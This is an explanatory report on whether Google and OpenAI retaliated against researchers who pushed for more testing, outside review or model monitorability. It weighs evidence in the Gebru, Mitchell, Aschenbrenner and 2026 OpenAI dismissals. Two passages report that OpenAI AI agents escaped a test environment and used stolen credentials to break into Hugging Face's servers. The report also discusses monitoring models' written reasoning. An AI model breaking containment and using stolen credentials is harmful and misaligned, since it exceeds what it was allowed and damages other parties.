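# AI researchers who called for more testing: dismissals, resignations, disbanded safety teams and the evidence of retaliation

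## What counts as retaliation, and what would show it

AI companies employ researchers to find out what could go wrong with their products. Since 2019, some of these researchers at Google, OpenAI, xAI and other companies have said their employers dismissed or sidelined them for asking for more testing, closer monitoring or outside review. Others resigned in protest, and several companies disbanded the teams that did this work. The employers deny retaliation and give other reasons. For example, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, as KJZZ reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

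An allegation of retaliation is a claim about why someone lost a job. Outsiders can usually confirm that the person lost the job, but the reason is much harder for them to establish.

### What safety teams do, and what more testing costs

A safety team is a group inside an AI company that tests models for danger, studies how to make them behave as intended, or sets limits on their use. Before a release, testers choose a particular harm to check for, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems. They give the model tasks that would reveal this ability in a closed-off computing environment and study what it does. Their results go to the people who decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. The tests can themselves be risky. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke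 out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Many current models reason through a problem in writing before they answer, and testers also read this reasoning. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing, mainly by reading that reasoning. A request for "more testing" can therefore mean longer or wider tests, a later release, a promise to keep the reasoning readable, or access for a third-party assessor (an outside organisation, such as the nonprofit METR, that examines a company's models or safety practices).

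Longer testing delays a release, and a competitor may release first. Tests also use computing power that could go into products. When Jan Leike resigned in 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment safety team, he complained that the team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

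Outside assessment requires AI companies to give up some secrecy. In autumn 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" but excluded some categories of information, including model architectures (the internal designs of its models), because of the risk of leaks. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports these terms, along with METR's statement that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a similar pilot.

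The costs can be evidence for or against a retaliatory motive. They give managers a reason to resent a colleague who keeps asking for more testing, but they also give the company an ordinary business reason to enforce its secrecy rules strictly, including against safety staff who deal with outsiders.

### The terms

Retaliation is harm that an employer does to an employee for raising a concern. The harm is called an adverse action, and it can be a dismissal, a demotion, removal from a project or a loss of pay, among other things. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under more than twenty federal laws. Its manual for investigators defines an adverse action fairly broadly, as any action that could dissuade a reasonable employee from speaking up.

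The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against discrimination at work, applies nearly the same test. Under its *Enforcement Guidance on Retaliation and Related Issues* (2016), a supervisor who leaves an employee out of one lunch with a few colleagues because she complained has not retaliated in the legal sense. Leaving her out of a regular weekly lunch for the whole unit might be retaliation. Discrimination law does not cover warnings about AI models, so the guidance is only an analogy here, though a well-developed one.

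Employment in the US is usually at will, so an employer may dismiss someone without giving a reason, unless a law forbids the actual reason. An employer that gives no reason may simply be using that right.

A pretext is a stated reason for an adverse action that is not the real one. Proving pretext does not by itself prove retaliation because, as the EEOC points out, an employer may give a false reason to cover up something else, such as embarrassing facts. A true reason does not rule out retaliation either, because the employer may have had both motives, and some of the laws that OSHA enforces allow a complaint to succeed on that basis.

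The law also covers less than the everyday meaning of "retaliation". It forbids employers to punish only certain reports of wrongdoing or danger, called protected disclosures. US protections for private-sector staff mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that warnings about AI safety generally fall outside them. An employer could therefore punish someone for such a warning without breaking the law.

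A chilling effect is silence among remaining staff who fear the same treatment. It can follow even a justified dismissal if colleagues believe it was retaliation. Their fear harms safety work, but it is poor evidence of what the employer intended.

### A dismissal, a resignation and a dissolved team

News coverage tends to treat dismissals, resignations and team closures as one story. Transformer's account of OpenAI in spring 2024, for example, grouped together two researchers whom the company had reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks, several people who had resigned, and the closure of the Superalignment team. That is a fair picture of who was leaving, but the events need to be considered separately as evidence of retaliation.

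A dismissal is plainly an adverse action. What remains to be shown is that the employee's concern caused it.

A resignation in protest is the employee's own act, so normally the employer has taken no adverse action. The exception is constructive dismissal, a resignation forced by intolerable treatment. OSHA requires that the employer deliberately created the conditions in response to the employee's concern, and that they were bad enough for a reasonable person to feel compelled to leave. Losing a long argument about priorities does not meet that test. Leike wrote of reaching a "breaking point" after such an argument, which explains why he left but is not a claim that OpenAI set out to drive him away. Something that happened before a resignation can still be retaliation. For example, a manager who cuts a team's computing power to punish its complaints has taken an adverse action whether or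 not anyone quits.

Sometimes the employer and the employee disagree about whether the employee resigned or was dismissed. In December 2020, Google told the staff of Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its ethical AI team, that it had accepted her resignation, but she said she had not resigned. She had told the company she would "work on a last date" if it could not meet her conditions in a dispute over a research paper, as MIT Technology Review reported in *A leading AI ethics researcher says she's been fired from Google* (2020). Under OSHA's guidance, an employer that treats an ambiguous act as a resignation without first asking the employee may have dismissed her.

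Disbanding a team counts as retaliation only if it leaves an identifiable person worse off, for example through a layoff or a transfer to less interesting work, and happens because that person raised a concern. The EEOC lists downsizing among the legitimate reasons for ending a job. Evidence of retaliation would come from comparing how the company treated team members who had spoken up with how it treated those who had not. If it moved all of them to equivalent jobs, it may have badly weakened its safety work without retaliating against anyone.

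### Six signs

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so investigators infer it from the circumstances. The six signs below draw on guidance from both agencies. They can help in judging a case, but no court requires all of them.

1. The decision-maker knew of the concern. Suspicion is enough for OSHA. So is an indirect route, in which a senior manager who knows nothing acts on the advice of a supervisor who knew and wanted the employee out.
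2. The timing was close. A short gap between the concern and the adverse action suggests a link, unless something else happened in between that would explain the action. A long gap does not clear the employer. The EEOC cites a hospital that dismissed a doctor five years after he had sued it, where a jury found retaliation on other evidence.
3. The stated reason is specific and can be checked. A named file, date and rule can turn out to be true or false. "Not sufficiently suited", an explanation in another case that the EEOC cites, was so vague that the court doubted whether it counted as a reason. If the employer honestly believed in misconduct that never took place, the dismissal was unfair, but it was not retaliation.
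4. Others who did the same thing were treated alike. The EEOC imagines a saleswoman with an excellent record who loses her job for swapping a shift at short notice, soon after her employer learns that she supported a colleague's harassment claim. Her co-workers swap shifts at short notice all the time, which suggests retaliation.
5. The employee was told the reason and could answer it. The support for this sign is thinner. In the doctor's case the lack of any chance to defend himself was one fact among several, and an at-will employer generally owes nobody a hearing. Still, an accusation without particulars is hard to rebut. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, says that he got his reason verbally, with no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
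6. The explanation stayed the same. One employer in the EEOC's collection first called a dismissal a reduction in staff, then a mutual decision, then a penalty for breaking company policy. A change can also be innocent, for instance when new facts come to light.

Knowledge and close timing point towards retaliation. The other four point away from it when present and, less strongly, towards it when missing.

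When a safety researcher is dismissed, the employer's knowledge of a complaint and the timing of the dismissal are weaker evidence of retaliation than usual. Raising concerns is a safety researcher's job, so managers nearly always know of some concern, and nearly any dismissal will come soon after one. Retaliation is easier to tell from an ordinary dismissal by looking at whether the employer treated others the same way and gave a reason that can be checked. In an EEOC example, an office manager announces online that she needs a discrimination lawyer, her managers see the post, and the company later dismisses her. Her claim fails because she had run up unauthorised overtime and repeatedly broken finance rules that the company enforced against others, and she already had written warnings.

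### An invented case

Suppose that Ruth, a tester at an AI company, emails the head of research on 2 March to ask for four more weeks of tests on a new model's hacking ability and for an outside assessor to see the results. He refuses. On 23 March the company dismisses her, with his approval, for copying test results to a private cloud account on 12 March. Ruth admits copying them, which she did so that she could work over the weekend.

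Ruth was dismissed only three weeks after raising a concern that the head of research knew about, which looks bad for the company. But the company cited a specific file, date and written rule, and the access log confirms its account. It gave the same reason to Ruth, her colleagues and a newspaper. Two other testers who copied files the year before received only warnings, but their files, unlike hers, contained nothing about an unreleased model. Ruth heard the charge in a ten-minute meeting and never saw the log.

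A better test than counting the signs of retaliation is whether the company would have dismissed Ruth for the copying if she had never sent the email. The answer may depend on who opened the access log, and why. If a routine scan flagged the file, the case for retaliation is weak. It is much stronger if, the morning after her email, the head of research told the security staff to start watching everything she did, and they caught the copying nine days later. The EEOC cites a ruling that a jury could infer pretext where an employer began investigating an employee shortly after she had engaged in protected activity. Ruth broke the rule in both cases, and the record that would show which one happened is in the company's files, which neither she nor a journalist can read.

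### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks evidence from weakest to strongest by how rigorously someone has tested the claim. A claim near the top may still be true.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One party's statement | That the employee or the company makes the claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Facts that both parties accept | The event, its date, often the stated reason | The motive |
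| Independent witnesses, or reporting from several sources | What managers said, how others fared | Memory, bias, what the sources could not see |
| Documents from the time | Who knew what, and when | What the party releasing them held back |
| An agency's finding after an investigation | Reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred | Whether the case would survive a full hearing |
| A court's finding after a trial | That retaliation more likely than not occurred, or that the employee failed to prove it | The true motive, where the employee failed to prove the claim |

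An employee's accusation, a company's denial and a newly filed lawsuit should all be classed as unproven claims. A ruling that lets a lawsuit continue doesn't necessarily establish retaliation either. Many of the decisions that the EEOC cites hold only that a jury could infer retaliation, and leave open whether it should. Occasionally one document or remark settles the matter, as when an employer told a worker whose testimony had damaged its case, "you no longer have a place here."

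Few disputes get beyond the first rows, because companies treat personnel matters as private. When OpenAI defended its 2026 dismissals, it said that its investigation had found more than the researchers' public letter mentioned, and that it generally keeps "individual employment matters private", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Keeping these matters private may be proper, but it leaves outsiders with an accusation and a denial.

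Confidentiality also binds the employee. The messages and test reports that might prove the case often belong to the company, and publishing them could be the kind of breach the company alleges. Some employment contracts also contain arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Sayidali and colleagues say that companies use these clauses to keep disputes out of view.

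A settlement ends a case before anyone rules on the employer's motive. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statistics FY2018* nevertheless groups settlements with findings of merit under "Positive Outcome for Complainant". Settlements are far more common than findings of merit. Of OSHA's 3,271 determinations in 2014, 2% were findings of merit, 13% were settlements between employee and employer, and 9% were settlements reached through another authority, according to Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws*. Employees withdrew 22% of the complaints, and OSHA dismissed 51%.

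These figures are old and cover every industry, so they cannot give the odds for an AI researcher. A dismissed complaint also does not always clear the employer. Under many of the laws in question, OSHA must dismiss a complaint even if the employee's concern contributed to the adverse action, as long as the employer shows convincingly that it would have done the same anyway.

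## Dismissals at Google and OpenAI from 2019 to early 2026

Between 2019 and early 2026, four researchers and a policy executive left Google or OpenAI after objecting to something their employer was doing. Three were dismissed and one resigned. Google and the fifth, Timnit Gebru, disagree about whether she resigned or was dismissed. Leaked emails document Gebru's dispute almost day by day. For the other four, the public evidence is little more than the employee's account, a short company statement and some anonymous sources.

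### Meredith Whittaker at Google, 2019

Whittaker led Google's Open Research group and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI at New York University. She wanted Google to drop certain projects and treat its staff better, but did not ask it for longer tests. She helped lead the campaign against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and was one of six women who organised a walkout in November 2018 over Google's handling of sexual harassment, according to a Bloomberg report in the Daily Maverick. In spring 2019 she signed a petition against a member of Google's new AI ethics council, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google soon dissolved the council.

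On 22 April 2019, Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, a YouTube marketing manager who had also organised the walkout, accused Google of retaliation in an internal letter. Whittaker wrote that after the council ended, she learned that her role would change dramatically and that to stay, she would have to give up her AI ethics work, including at AI Now. Google denied retaliating and said it regularly reassigns employees "to keep pace with evolving business needs" (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*).

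Whittaker gave more dates at a staff meeting that Friday, which Packt Hub summarised. Her manager had told her in late December that she would probably need to leave the Cloud division. In March the same manager said Cloud wanted more revenue and her ethics work no longer fitted. On 1 April Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, approved her transfer to his side of the company, but the transfer was cancelled two weeks after the petition went out. She left in July and wrote in a farewell note, "It's clear Google isn't a place where I can continue this work." Her fellow organisers published the note under the name GoogleWalkout, in *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*.

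These dates give each side some support. The petition can't be the reason Whittaker's manager wanted her out of Cloud, since that began about three months earlier. The walkout could be the reason, but so could Cloud's need for revenue. The cancelled transfer looks worse for Google because, by Whittaker's account, someone reversed an approval soon after she had embarrassed the company again. Google has not released the messages that would show who reversed it and why.

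Stapleton said that two months after the walkout, her managers told her she would be demoted and lose half of the people who reported to her. She said Google backed down only when her lawyer contacted the company. Google executives told staff that she was "never demoted". She left in June.

### Timnit Gebru at Google, December 2020

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In autumn 2020 they wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others about the risks of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* contained no new experiments. It surveyed earlier work on the models' energy use, their capacity to mislead people, and the racist and sexist language in their training data. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced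 Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), it also argued that datasets "too large to document" are inherently risky because nobody can properly check them for bias. This argument is fairly close to a request for more testing.

Gebru's superiors knew about the paper early. When she told Dean about it in October, he answered that he "would definitely learn from reading it" (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). Vice reported that she submitted it for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day.

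On 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the objections, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and notes from the time, the document suggested no specific edits. One objection was that the paper was too bleak. Another was that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru sent back six pages of questions and answers. On 30 November, Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the names.

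Gebru sent two emails the next day. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after making sure her team was stable. Outsiders know this email only from descriptions.

The second email went to a mailing list for women and their allies at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints it in full. Much of it is about discrimination. Gebru told her colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference", meaning documents about diversity, and said that speaking up for underrepresented groups made life at Google worse. She described the order to retract the paper as "silencing marginalized voices" and suggested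 seeking outside pressure, for instance from Congress.

Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google could not meet the conditions and was accepting Gebru's resignation, according to lines of the reply that Gebru posted and MIT Technology Review quoted. She added that the resignation would take effect that day because the message to the mailing list was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

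Even if the first email was a resignation, Google chose the date and cited the second email as its reason for doing so. A vice-president had linked a complaint to an adverse action in writing, only a day after the complaint. Google's best answer is that it objected to a manager telling hundreds of colleagues to stop work on diversity programmes, not to her saying that Google discriminated. An employer can fairly make that distinction, but it is hard to apply here because she did both in the same paragraph of the email. Because the email complained of discrimination, it may also have had more legal protection than the paper.

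On 3 December, Dean told staff why Google objected to the paper. He wrote that the company had received it only a day before the deadline, instead of the required two weeks, and that it "ignored too much relevant research" on making models more efficient and less biased. Google employees disputed the first point with data from internal reviews. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, disputed the second, saying that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's own reviewers later accepted the paper.

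A weak paper would justify only an order to revise it, so none of this settles why Gebru lost her job. Several other researchers wrote papers that worried Google, and their treatment is a more useful comparison. Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", and reviewers of one paper said to "take great care to strike a positive tone", according to The Verge Today (2020), citing Reuters. Researchers told Simonite that they could usually work through such objections, but Gebru got little opportunity to. Google said this was because managers feared she would spread their feedback around the company. However, Simonite describes no other author who responded with conditions for staying, and one colleague thought Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm".

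On 19 February 2021, Google announced that it had ended its inquiry into her exit, but it withheld the findings. Dean apologised for not handling the matter "with more sensitivity". Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that he also promised a streamlined process for publishing research and new procedures for sensitive departures. Another executive told staff that approvals would become smoother and more consistent by the end of June, according to Botgadget's *Google reportedly promises change to research team after high-profile firings* (2021).

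A Google source told Simonite that, under the clearer process, projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had already complained in an internal email that company lawyers had changed a paper on language models to play down the problems it reported. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

Gebru tweeted that Google was now going to do "some of the things I presumably got fired asking for", according to The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021). She has a point about the review process, but an employer can fix a bad procedure without having retaliated against the person who complained about it.

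### Margaret Mitchell at Google, February 2021

Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would support Google's claim that it could police itself. After Gebru's exit, Mitchell criticised Google on Twitter and called the dismissal "a really, really, really terrible decision" in an email to the company. Google began investigating her shortly afterwards, according to VentureBeat.

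Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell had written a script to search her work email for her notes on alleged discrimination. On 20 January Google said that she had set off an internal security system and that it had suspended her. It dismissed her on 19 February, hours after announcing the end of the Gebru inquiry. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quotes Google's statement that its review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had dismissed her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

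Both accounts could be true. Notes about how managers treated a colleague may well contain other employees' private data, and a script that gathers them could also collect business documents. As with the invented Ruth in the previous section, the question is whether Google would have dismissed someone who moved the same files for a more ordinary reason.

In Google's favour, it gave the same explanation in January and in February, and it says an automatic alarm caught Mitchell. But Google is the only source for the alarm. The logs and the list of files are not public, and neither is any record of what happened to other employees who moved confidential files. The case also shows how hard it can be to document a complaint from inside a company. The evidence Mitchell wanted was in her work email, and collecting it gave Google its reason to dismiss her.

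### The employees' letter of March 2021

By mid-December 2020, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling Gebru's dismissal "an act of retaliation", according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Two weeks after Mitchell's dismissal, the staff group Google Walkout for Change published a second letter, asking lawmakers to strengthen whistleblower protection for AI researchers and other tech workers. The group also asked academic conferences to refuse papers edited by corporate lawyers and sponsorship from companies that retaliate against ethics researchers, VentureBeat reported. By then, the conference that published the *Stochastic Parrots* paper had suspended Google's sponsorship.

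The signatures show what many colleagues believed, but most signatories had no direct knowledge of the decision. Their signatures are better evidence of a chilling effect than of why the decision was made. One person familiar with Google's AI ethics work told VentureBeat of a "deep sense of fear" among employees from underrepresented groups, who worried that colleagues would file complaints to push them out if they pressed too hard.

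### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, April 2024

Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote an internal memo complaining about the company's security and shared it with the board. He then received a formal warning from human resources, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who had also spent time on the safety team, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story for The Information, could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked.

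On a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said the leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback the year before. He denied that it contained sensitive information. He also said OpenAI told him explicitly when it dismissed him that the security memo was "a major reason", as quoted by NDTV. He said the company's leaders were unhappy because the board had "hassled" them about security, and that OpenAI had questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

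If Aschenbrenner remembers the remark accurately, OpenAI came close to admitting retaliation. He took his concern to the board, whose job is to oversee the managers he was complaining about, so OpenAI could not easily call the memo a leak. But he is the only public source for the remark, and the written warning would be the best check on it. His account would be much more believable if the warning objected to his sending the memo to the board, and weaker if it was about something else, such as his tone.

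The alleged leak is ambiguous in the same way as Mitchell's files. Aschenbrenner agrees that he sent the document outside OpenAI, but he did so in 2023, and the company dismissed him in April 2024. Whether the leak was the reason for his dismissal depends a lot on when and how OpenAI found out.

Izmailov's dismissal might help OpenAI's case, since it suggests that the company also punished leaks by someone who had not written to the board. That depends on what he did, which is not public. OpenAI may also have had a motive that had little to do with security. Woo and Palazzolo describe Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. If OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for siding with Sutskever, the dismissal was unfair and the leak was a pretext, but it was not retaliation for the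 memo.

Later security failures at OpenAI don't show whether the company dismissed Aschenbrenner over his warning either. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 makes worries about OpenAI's security look more reasonable in general, but it came two years after he left, and his warning could have been right even if the company dismissed him for something else.

### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI, January 2026

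Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president of product policy. In October 2025, according to The American Bazaar, Altman announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would let users who had verified their age have erotic conversations. She opposed the plan. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence.

OpenAI told her that it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that the allegation was "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Currency that she had "made valuable contributions", and it denies that her departure was related to issues she had raised.

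The only public evidence that she was dismissed for opposing adult mode is that the dismissal came after her objections. The reports do not say when she objected, so it is unclear how much time passed between the two. Headlines mention both together, which makes her opposition look like the cause of her dismissal.

A colleague's complaint also differs from a breach that managers discover themselves. An employer has to take an allegation of discrimination seriously whoever is accused, and it has good reason to keep the details private to protect the person who complained. Somebody may have encouraged the complaint, or judged it more harshly, because of the argument over adult mode. Checking this would require the complaint, its date, the investigator's findings and the outcomes of similar complaints at OpenAI. None of these is public, so outsiders can say less about this case than about the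 others.

### An employee who went public and stayed

Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Google, openly criticised the company for almost two years without losing her job. In April 2019, when Whittaker and Stapleton held their staff meeting, she wrote on Twitter that their experience was "just the tip of the iceberg". In December 2020, by then a member of the Ethical AI team, she sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter on the team's behalf. In it, the team accused Google of retaliating against Gebru and said of one executive, "We have lost trust in her as a leader", according to Fortune (2020). In February 2021 she tweeted that Google's research leaders did not know the meaning of accountability. Axios quoted her and still described her as a Google researcher.

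Google evidently did not dismiss everyone who publicly accused it of retaliation. This mildly supports its claim that it acted against Gebru and Mitchell because of what they did, not because they had spoken up. Hanna did not lead the team, however, and a company may tolerate criticism from a researcher that it would punish in a manager. Employees who kept their jobs may still have faced retaliation. The March 2021 letter accused Google's leaders of "harassing and intimidating" other members of the Ethical AI team.

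### Comparing the cases

| Sign | Whittaker | Gebru | Mitchell | Aschenbrenner | Beiermeister |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer knew of the concern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| Close timing | Yes, though the first move came before the petition | One day | Weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Specific reason that can be checked | Partly | Yes, the email is public | Specific, but the logs are private | Partly; he admits sharing a document | Not from outside |
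| Others treated alike | Unknown | Other authors could usually revise | Unknown | One other dismissal, details unknown | Unknown |
| Told the reason and able to answer | Told; talks over several months | Told by email, with immediate effect | Unclear | Told, by his account | Told; the rest is unknown |
| Explanation stayed the same | Broadly | Yes, though it combined a resignation with misconduct | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

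The table's row on equal treatment is nearly empty because employers hold that information and have little reason to publish it. Gebru's case is the exception because her colleagues knew how Google had handled their own papers.

In the three undisputed dismissals, the employer cited misconduct, not the employee's views. Beiermeister denies the alleged conduct. If the allegation is false and OpenAI knew it, the stated reason was a pretext. The cases of Mitchell and Aschenbrenner are harder to judge. While pursuing a concern, each did something that their employer could plausibly call a breach, so the stated reason may have been both true and an excuse.

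The five also disagreed with their employers about different things. Whittaker objected to military work and to how Google treated its staff, Gebru and Mitchell to bias in language models and discrimination at work, Aschenbrenner to weak security, and Beiermeister to a product decision. Only the *Stochastic Parrots* paper came close to asking for more testing, and by the end Gebru's dispute with Google was as much about who had the right to block her research as about the paper itself. These cases are therefore better evidence of how two companies handled internal critics than of how AI companies respond when a researcher asks for more testing.

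## Three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. Their requests were much closer to calls for more testing than those in the earlier cases. Tomek Korbak wanted an outside assessor to see more of the company's records. Mikita Balesni wanted AI companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang wanted the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and that their concerns played no part.

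Much more is public about this dispute than about the earlier ones. All three researchers described what OpenAI had told them, the company responded, and The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the preceding months in an article that Hindustan Times republished. But OpenAI has not released its internal investigation, so most of what outsiders know comes from the researchers or the company.

### The Hugging Face incident and the researchers' work

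In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, to get information for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI let METR investigate. Two METR staff members did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. Even so, their report in late August revealed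 how large the attack had been and alarmed people outside OpenAI, including Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned days later.

OpenAI's researchers investigated the attack by reading what the agents had written while reasoning. The practical case for monitorability is that the investigators would have had less evidence if the agents had done more of their thinking without writing it down.

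*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni of 8 October, describes what each of them did at the company. Korbak worked on monitorability, looked for the cause of its decline in OpenAI's newest models, and was METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of the assessor Apollo Research, tested whether models behaved as intended and also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. She also coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown, and a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees later used the term. Some news reports say all three investigated the attack, but KJZZ says only two did, and the letter mentions no such role for Wang.

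OpenAI knew Korbak's and Balesni's views when it hired them. In 2025 the two had led a paper arguing that companies should keep their AI models' reasoning readable. Wang and senior people at OpenAI were co-authors.

### From the proposal to the dismissals

In summer 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. This design might make a model more capable, but testers would have less of its reasoning to read. A company that gave up the design alone could fall behind, so Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to give it up together. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

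Balesni told the Journal that he discussed this version with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared it with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and, he says, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. An agreement between rival companies requires talking to outsiders, so these contacts were part of the project from the start.

Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team that worked with METR. He and Greenblatt wrote to each other on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

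On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused" but also warned of a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

Later in September, OpenAI's security investigators called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

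The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Its sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the same day that three people, whom it did not name, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*). The researchers say they did not tip off the press.

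They addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisory council. A research leader answered it in a memo to staff on 7 October, saying the company "strongly" agreed with its recommendations. The three published the letter the next day, and each included a personal account of being dismissed. On 9 October, OpenAI replied publicly that they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" which the letter did not mention.

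### The reason OpenAI gave Korbak

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. In his post of 8 October he complained that he got no details. He later told the Journal he was accused of using "unsanctioned channels", and both he and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. So he had some idea of what the company objected to, though perhaps not which conversations it meant or which rule it thought he had broken.

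He replied that talking to METR was his job and that disappearing messages are "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow them as they stood. This is a weaker claim than saying that he complied, because someone can try to follow a rule and still break it. If the rule was unclear, dismissing him for breaking it was harsh, but the lack of clarity alone would not make the dismissal retaliation.

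Korbak himself believes that OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

### The reason OpenAI gave Balesni

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ reported that he called the stated reason "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns.

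All three deny leaking to The Information and say its article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies leaking to the site. Whether Balesni told Greenblatt too much is a separate question, but an inquiry into one leak can uncover an unrelated breach.

Balesni defends his contacts with Greenblatt by citing the authorisation, his regular check-ins with his managers and the care he took to remove sensitive details. This implies that the material originally contained such details, and OpenAI may have thought that he left too many in. The best evidence would be the copy he sent, the internal version and whatever message authorised the conversation. If the authorisation covered the proposal and the copy contained no secrets, OpenAI's case against him would largely depend on the disappearing messages and the breach it has not described.

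If a manager on the exit call really objected to how much Balesni spoke to safety organisations, and not to anything he disclosed, OpenAI was punishing something very close to a request for outside review. Balesni is the only public source for the manager's remark.

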